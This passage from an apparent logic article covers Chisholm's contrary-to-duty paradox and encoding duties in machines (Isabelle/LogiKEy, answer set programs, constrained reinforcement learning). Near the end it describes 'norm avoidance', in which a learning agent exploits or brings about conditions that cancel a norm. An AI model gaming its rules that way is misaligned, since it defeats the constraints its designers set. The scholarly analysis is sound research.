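Adding "at time 1" to every line does not remove the contradiction. Giving the dog and the sign different times would remove it, but would misstate the rules.

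Line 6 is allowed because these systems treat present facts as settled. If the dog's presence is settled, there is a dog in every open history, so it ought to be that there is a dog. This contradicts line 1 even without the sign. In such a system, nobody can currently be violating a duty about the present.

Van Eck's system avoids this by counting a history as open at a given time if it matches the actual past *before* that time. The dog's presence is then not yet settled, and the rules are consistent. But line 6 no longer follows, so an obligation for the owner to put up a sign cannot be derived. Adding time has achieved nothing, because the consistency comes from the two-place operator.

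### Violated duties and suspended duties

Prakken and Sergot accept that line 6 does not follow. They treat the dog as a context, like the killing in Doe's case. The duty to put up a sign becomes unconditional only if that context is objectively settled, and an owner's firm decision to keep the dog does not settle it. The owner may consult the rule for dog owners, but the rule against dogs still binds him. Unlike Carmo and Jones, they see no need to call one of these duties "actual" and the other "ideal", because both apply.

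This account treats the two conditionals differently. "If there is no dog, there must be no sign" does not depend on a breach, so it is read as an ordinary conditional duty that applies whenever there is no dog. An owner with a dog and a sign therefore owes a fine for the dog and nothing for the sign. Treating the conditionals differently breaks Carmo and Jones's requirement that both have the same form, but here there is a reason for the difference.

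Prakken and Sergot use another set of cottage rules to separate a violation from an exception:

1. No cottage may have a fence.
2. Any fence that someone puts up anyway must be white.
3. Seaside cottages are exempt from rule 1.

A seaside owner who puts up a fence does not violate rule 1, because rule 3 suspends it. An inland owner with a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1, and must pay any fine for having a fence.

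Some logicians have tried to handle timeless cases with non-monotonic logic, in which new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. This works for genuine exceptions. If you have promised to have tea with a friend but your mother falls ill and needs help with her shopping, the duty to help her may override the promise. But if the rule about white fences overrode the ban on fences in the same way, the ban would no longer apply to the inland owner once he put up a fence. He would then be in the same position as the seaside owner, and the logic could not explain why he owes a fine.

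Daniel Bonevac's 1998 proposal is more careful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that someone who breaks a promise still has the duty to keep it and loses only the derived duty not to apologise, because factual detachment takes priority over deontic detachment. The encyclopedia objects that anyone who apologises should count as violating the derived duty too. But if a dog owner does no further wrong by putting up the sign, then someone who has broken a promise does no further wrong by apologising, so Bonevac's proposal seems to survive this objection.

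On the contextual view, having the dog still counts as a violation. But as long as the owner can remove the dog, he can conclude at most that there ought to be a sign *given* that there is a dog. People ordinarily go further and say that he ought to put one up.

### How "ought" depends on what speakers take as given

Thomason returned to the paradox in 2014 with Catharine Saint-Croix, and they argued that it has no single solution because it contains several problems: the meaning of "ought" depends on context, "ought" interacts with "if", and some "oughts" express general rules that allow exceptions.

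They study the first two problems with a card game. Jones sees a queen and a two, and chooses one of them in each of two rounds.

| First choice | Second choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| queen | queen | $500 |
| queen | two | $0 |
| two | queen | $250 |
| two | two | $350 |

Jones ought to choose the queen first. If he chooses the two instead, he ought to choose the two again, since that pays $350 rather than $250. But it is false that he ought to choose the queen first and the two second, which pays nothing. They argue that "ought" selects the best of the options that speakers treat as open. Once speakers accept that Jones has chosen the two, only the last two rows remain.

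An if-clause narrows the options in the same way, but only for the sentence it belongs to. Factual detachment is therefore invalid if the options stay fixed throughout an argument. In conversation, though, asserting the condition removes the options that conflict with it, and the speaker can then assert the unconditional "ought". Saint-Croix and Thomason call such an inference pragmatically valid. Chisholm's four sentences can all be true in one context, but no single context makes them all natural to say, so readers change context as they go. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025) also let if-clauses restrict the options, and combine this with a three-valued logic of "if".

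The third problem concerns standing rules. Someone told "You ought to pay this bill" might naturally reply, "Sure, I ought to, but I can't pay it till I have the money," accepting the rule but adding an exception. Saint-Croix and Thomason compare such rules to "She jogs home from work", which is true even if she sometimes takes the bus. We can apply these rules to new cases by default, and they can support many of the inferences that deontic detachment was supposed to justify.

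Because speakers can change what they take as given at any moment, this approach also works for the dog example. Once they take the dog as given, they can say there ought to be a sign. To add that there ought to be no dog, they must bring the other options back into consideration. This seems to match how people talk, but it leaves open a question Won raises about pragmatic validity. If "he ought to tell" and "he ought not to tell" are both available in suitable contexts, why should only the second guide Jones once he has broken his duty?

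### Standing rules and verdicts

Suppose Jones is a firefighter who has a duty to help his neighbours, and he misses the last train that would get him there. Won asks a theory to meet three requirements:

- Jones still has the duty to go, and he has violated it.
- It follows that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.
- These "oughts" do not conflict or combine into bad advice, such as going without telling.

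Won calls this the CTD Trilemma (for "contrary-to-duty"), because theories based on a ranking can meet any two requirements but not all three. If a theory assumes that the actual world is among the best, factual detachment works, but nobody can violate a duty. Without that assumption, violations are possible, but factual detachment fails. Adjusting the theory to allow both violations and factual detachment leads to the pragmatic oddity.

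Won also thinks the temporal view misses this case, because on that view Jones's duty to go disappears once he can no longer go, just as it would if bad weather had stopped all the trains. Temporal logicians can partly answer this by pointing to an earlier time when he ought to have caught the train and did not. They can't give that answer for the dog and the sign.

Won's solution distinguishes the "ought" that states a standing rule from the "ought" that gives a verdict on what to do now. Suppose Jane is called for jury duty but has been the victim of a similar crime and doubts that she can be objective. As a rule, she ought to serve, but her verdict may be that she ought not to. Chisholm's first three sentences are rules, and together they rank the possibilities. The fact that Jones is not going rules out some of them, and the verdict is that he ought not to tell. The rule that he ought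 to go still holds after he breaks it, but it does not combine with the verdict because the two "oughts" have different meanings.

Carmo and Jones also used two "oughts", but Won makes it clearer which one should guide action. It is still unclear which facts a verdict may take as given. Won concludes from the dog's presence that there ought to be a sign, without asking whether the owner could remove the dog. But as long as Jones can still catch the train, Won does not conclude that he ought to keep quiet from the fact that he will stay at home. The obvious difference is that the dog is already there and Jones's absence is still in the future, so the account of verdicts seems to need a distinction between present and future after all.

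## What the paradox means for writing duties into machines

A machine programmed to follow rules will sometimes break one, for example when a sensor fails, a user overrides a setting, or two regulations make incompatible demands. The rules must still specify what the machine should do next, so they need to include contrary-to-duty obligations. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a separate component, an "ethical reasoner", to apply such rules. A planner, which may be a neural network, suggests actions, and the ethical reasoner checks each critical action against explicit legal and ethical rules before the machine carries it out. The check can be no more reliable than the logic it uses, and a small example about data protection shows how SDL fails.

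### One breach in a rule base

Three rules apply to a company that holds data about a customer, Peter. The first two come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and the third from elsewhere, such as the company's agreement with him.

1. The company ought to process the data lawfully.
2. If it does not process the data lawfully, it ought to erase them.
3. It ought to be that if it processes the data lawfully, it does not erase them.

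The company then processes Peter's data unlawfully. Let l stand for "the company processes the data lawfully", e for "the company erases the data", and k for "someone kills Mary", which does not appear in any of the rules.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(l) | rule 1 |
| 2 | ¬l → O(e) | rule 2 |
| 3 | O(l → ¬e) | rule 3 |
| 4 | ¬l | the breach |
| 5 | O(¬e) | lines 1 and 3, distribution |
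| 6 | O(e) | lines 2 and 4 |
| 7 | O(e ∧ ¬e) | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | O(k) | line 7, since a contradiction entails everything |

These formulas have the same form as the mixed translation of Chisholm's sentences. Benzmüller and colleagues entered the rules into Isabelle, a program for checking proofs and searching for proofs and counterexamples. Its model finder, Nitpick, could not find a situation in which all the premises were true. Its provers derived a contradiction within milliseconds, and also proved that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought to keep them, and that someone ought to kill Mary. The proof about Mary does not use axiom D, so dropping that axiom would not have prevented it. After one mishandled record, an ethical reasoner built on these rules would classify every possible action as obligatory.

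### Theorem provers with a two-place "ought"

LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and his co-authors, lets designers replace the logic while keeping the same provers. Isabelle uses higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as individual things, so designers can define other logics within it. A formula becomes a function that assigns true or false to each world, and O(B/A) becomes the claim that every best A-world is a B-world.

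One of the logics they embed this way is Åqvist's system E, a member of the Hansson family. The definitions take about thirty lines of code, and the embedding has been proved faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

In simplified form, the data rules in E are O(l), O(e/¬l) and O(¬e/l). Nitpick now finds a model in which the rules and the breach are all true, and the duty to kill Mary no longer follows.

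The designer still has to make the program query what the company ought to do with the data *given* the breach. As in Jones's case, the premises yield O(¬e), the duty that ignores the breach, and not O(e), so a query that leaves out the breach returns the wrong answer, "keep them".

The company cannot undo the breach, but declaring it settled by adding □¬l to the rules brings back the original problem. In E, □ means "true in every world". If l is false in every world, then l → k is true in every world for any k. Whatever is true in every world is also obligatory in E, so O(l → k) follows, and together with O(l) it gives O(k). The designer must either record the breach as a fact about the actual world only, or remove the duty that nobody can now meet.

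LogiKEy also includes SDL and Carmo and Jones's logic. There have been early experiments with input/output logic, which treats a norm as a procedure for turning facts into obligations rather than as a true or false statement. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes how students use this collection. The students test four SDL translations of Chisholm's sentences in Isabelle, and the results match those derived by hand. They then move on to the logics of Åqvist and of Carmo and Jones.

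Faithfulness guarantees only that the program matches the logic. A faithful embedding of the axioms that Kjos-Hanssen studied would still imply that James ought to get a C when he could get a B.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, used LogiKEy to combine language models with Isabelle. A model receives a premise, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows, and translates all three into formulas. Isabelle then tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. One possible error message is that a conditional norm is "not detachable", which is a practical instance of the problem of factual detachment.

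One study tested two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, on 103 examples. In one, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. Each model used ordinary first-order logic, SDL, E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. GPT-4o with SDL had the best result, 80 of the 103 examples (77.67 percent). The models made more syntax errors in the two logics designed for contrary-to-duty cases. However, the examples mainly concern conflicting reasons, exceptions and general logic, so SDL's lead is weak evidence of how it would handle a violated duty.

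### Norms as constraints in a logic program

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) represents duties in answer set programming (ASP), where a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. The paper treats each such set as an acceptable world and each duty as a constraint on acceptable worlds. Its programs, which express Chisholm's example in four lines, use two kinds of negation. "-go" means that Jones definitely does not go, while "not go" means only that the program cannot prove that he goes.

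| Program line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `-go :- not go, not -go.` | Jones must go, unless something else establishes that he does not |
| `:- go, not tell.` | if he goes, he must tell |
| `:- -go, not -tell.` | if he does not go, he must not tell |
| `-go.` | he does not go |

The solver finds one acceptable world, in which Jones stays at home and does not tell his neighbours he is coming. The same method works for the example of the dog and the warning sign, without dates or a two-place obligation operator.

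But the fact that Jones does not go preempts the constraint that he must go, so the first duty disappears and the solution contains no sign that he did anything wrong. Gupta and colleagues deliberately drop a duty when someone violates it, and they see it as an advantage that they need no concept of violation.

If we delete the last line and let the solver assume either that Jones goes or that he does not, it finds two acceptable worlds, one where he goes and tells and one where he stays at home and keeps quiet. The program does not rank the first above the second. In effect, the first line requires Jones to go unless he does not go, which is a duty nobody can break. A machine that used this program to choose its actions could stay at home. Removing the "unless" restores the duty, but then the fact that Jones does not go leaves no acceptable world, much as it produces a contradiction in SDL.

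Prakken and Sergot's distinction between a violation and an exception applies here. Preemption suits the seaside cottage's fence but not the inland one.

A program can keep some record of the failure by naming the condition that preempts a duty. Gupta and colleagues do this in an example where Jones borrows Smith's car and ought to return it by noon. In one test, he falls ill at hour 8 and returns the car at hour 14, and the solution includes the fact `fail_to_return_by_noon`. The program derives the failure from his illness, which is an excuse. If he were late for no listed reason, the program would find no acceptable world. The designer must therefore anticipate every reason for failing, and the program still cannot represent an inexcusable failure together with the duties that follow from it.

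Ranking the worlds would help. Gupta and his co-authors mention earlier work by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter that uses soft constraints, which a world can violate with a penalty. Such a program could rank the world where Jones goes highest and still have a best option when he does not.

### Agents that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, which selects an action in each state. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents a way to check such policies against duties. In its logic, an agent ought to ensure that A if every optimal policy ensures it. The program finds an optimal policy, removes all other actions, and checks whether the required statement holds. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, each reported obligation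 check took 21 to 25 seconds.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain contrary-to-duty obligations with a medicine cabinet. The cabinet ought to be full, and if it isn't, the agent ought to ensure an order is placed next. Their test uses a simulated drone in a windy city, where each move succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise takes the drone in another direction. A high reward at a checkpoint gives the drone a duty to be there after its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind pushes it north towards a playground, its new duty is to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They forced the drone north and verified the second duty from there.

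Forcing the violation matters because the rule uses an ordinary "if", which makes it trivially true in any run where the drone does not go north. But this is an easy case for logics that include time, unlike the case of the dog and the sign, because the drone violates the first duty at one step and can meet the second at the next. The duties also come from the rewards, so the check shows what an optimal drone would do after a gust of wind, and people must still judge whether it ought to do that.

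Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also modified policies to meet duties that did not follow from the rewards. In another version of the drone example, the drone earns the most by flying over the playground to a hospital, with an expected utility of 142. They required it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. Their algorithm adjusted the policy to raise this probability whenever it was too low, and to raise the utility otherwise. The resulting policy stayed close to the threshold, with a utility of almost 120. But the drone may still cross the playground on up to a quarter of its flights, and the rule does not specify what it should do then.

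In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) build the constraint into each step of improving the policy. They prove that their method reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall. The method rules out any policy that violates the constraint, so a designer who wants a follow-up duty must write it into the constraint.

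Another option is a "shield" that blocks forbidden actions during training. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents this way without also teaching them the rule, the agents did not learn to avoid the forbidden states. Without the shield, their average probability of complying fell below 0.2. Shielded agents also get no practice recovering from a violation.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the learning agent a set of advisors that represent different stakeholders and exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Alcaraz builds partly on a design by Neufeld, in which a reasoner uses labels on each state to detect violations, and the agent learns to put compliance before its main task. In Neufeld's design, a violation still counts as a violation and affects what the agent learns.

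Allowing arguments against a norm creates a new risk, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent can learn to exploit the conditions under which a norm no longer applies, and may bring them about itself. In the logic program for Jones, an extreme case, staying at home is enough to cancel his duty to go. Carmo and Jones's notion of actual obligations faced a similar objection.

### Whether machines need a logic of "ought"

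Some researchers doubt that learning agents need deontic logic. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman argued in a 2016 paper, cited by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, that reinforcement learning is a sufficient foundation for ethical decisions. Chisholm's story seems to support this view. An agent with a good ranking of outcomes would go to help its neighbours and tell them it was coming. If it could no longer go, it would choose the best remaining option and not tell them. It would not need to derive any sentence about what it ought to do, so it would never reach the contradiction. The Hansson–Lewis solution also consists of a ranking, and a learned ranking could contain the same information.

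Makarova and Abbas reply that a single numerical reward cannot express some common goals. That is a problem for the general claim, but not for this example, since it is easy to assign numbers to Chisholm's four worlds in the right order.

A better reply is that people have to state the rules and check them. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing tasks quickly. It should also usually serve breakfast after the shower, give medication after breakfast except on fasting days, and let the person linger over coffee. A designer can write down these norms one by one, but turning them into a single set of rewards is error-prone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add that balancing rewards becomes more arbitrary when there are more moral conflicts.

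In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) objects that using rewards to teach ethics tends to assume consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Her agent learns explicit rules that connect facts to duties. If the agent passes a drowning person while delivering a package, a human judge can tell it that there was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule to that effect. People can inspect and correct that rule much more easily than a change to a learned ranking.

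These replies support using a logic to specify and check an agent's behaviour, but they do not show that the agent must reason in deontic logic whenever it acts. A learned ranking could still choose the actions. However, anyone responsible for the agent needs to know whether it took a second-best option because it broke a rule or because an exception applied, and a ranking alone does not show this. A logic used for this purpose must still work after a violation, because a checker based on SDL could approve any action once the agent had broken its first rule.
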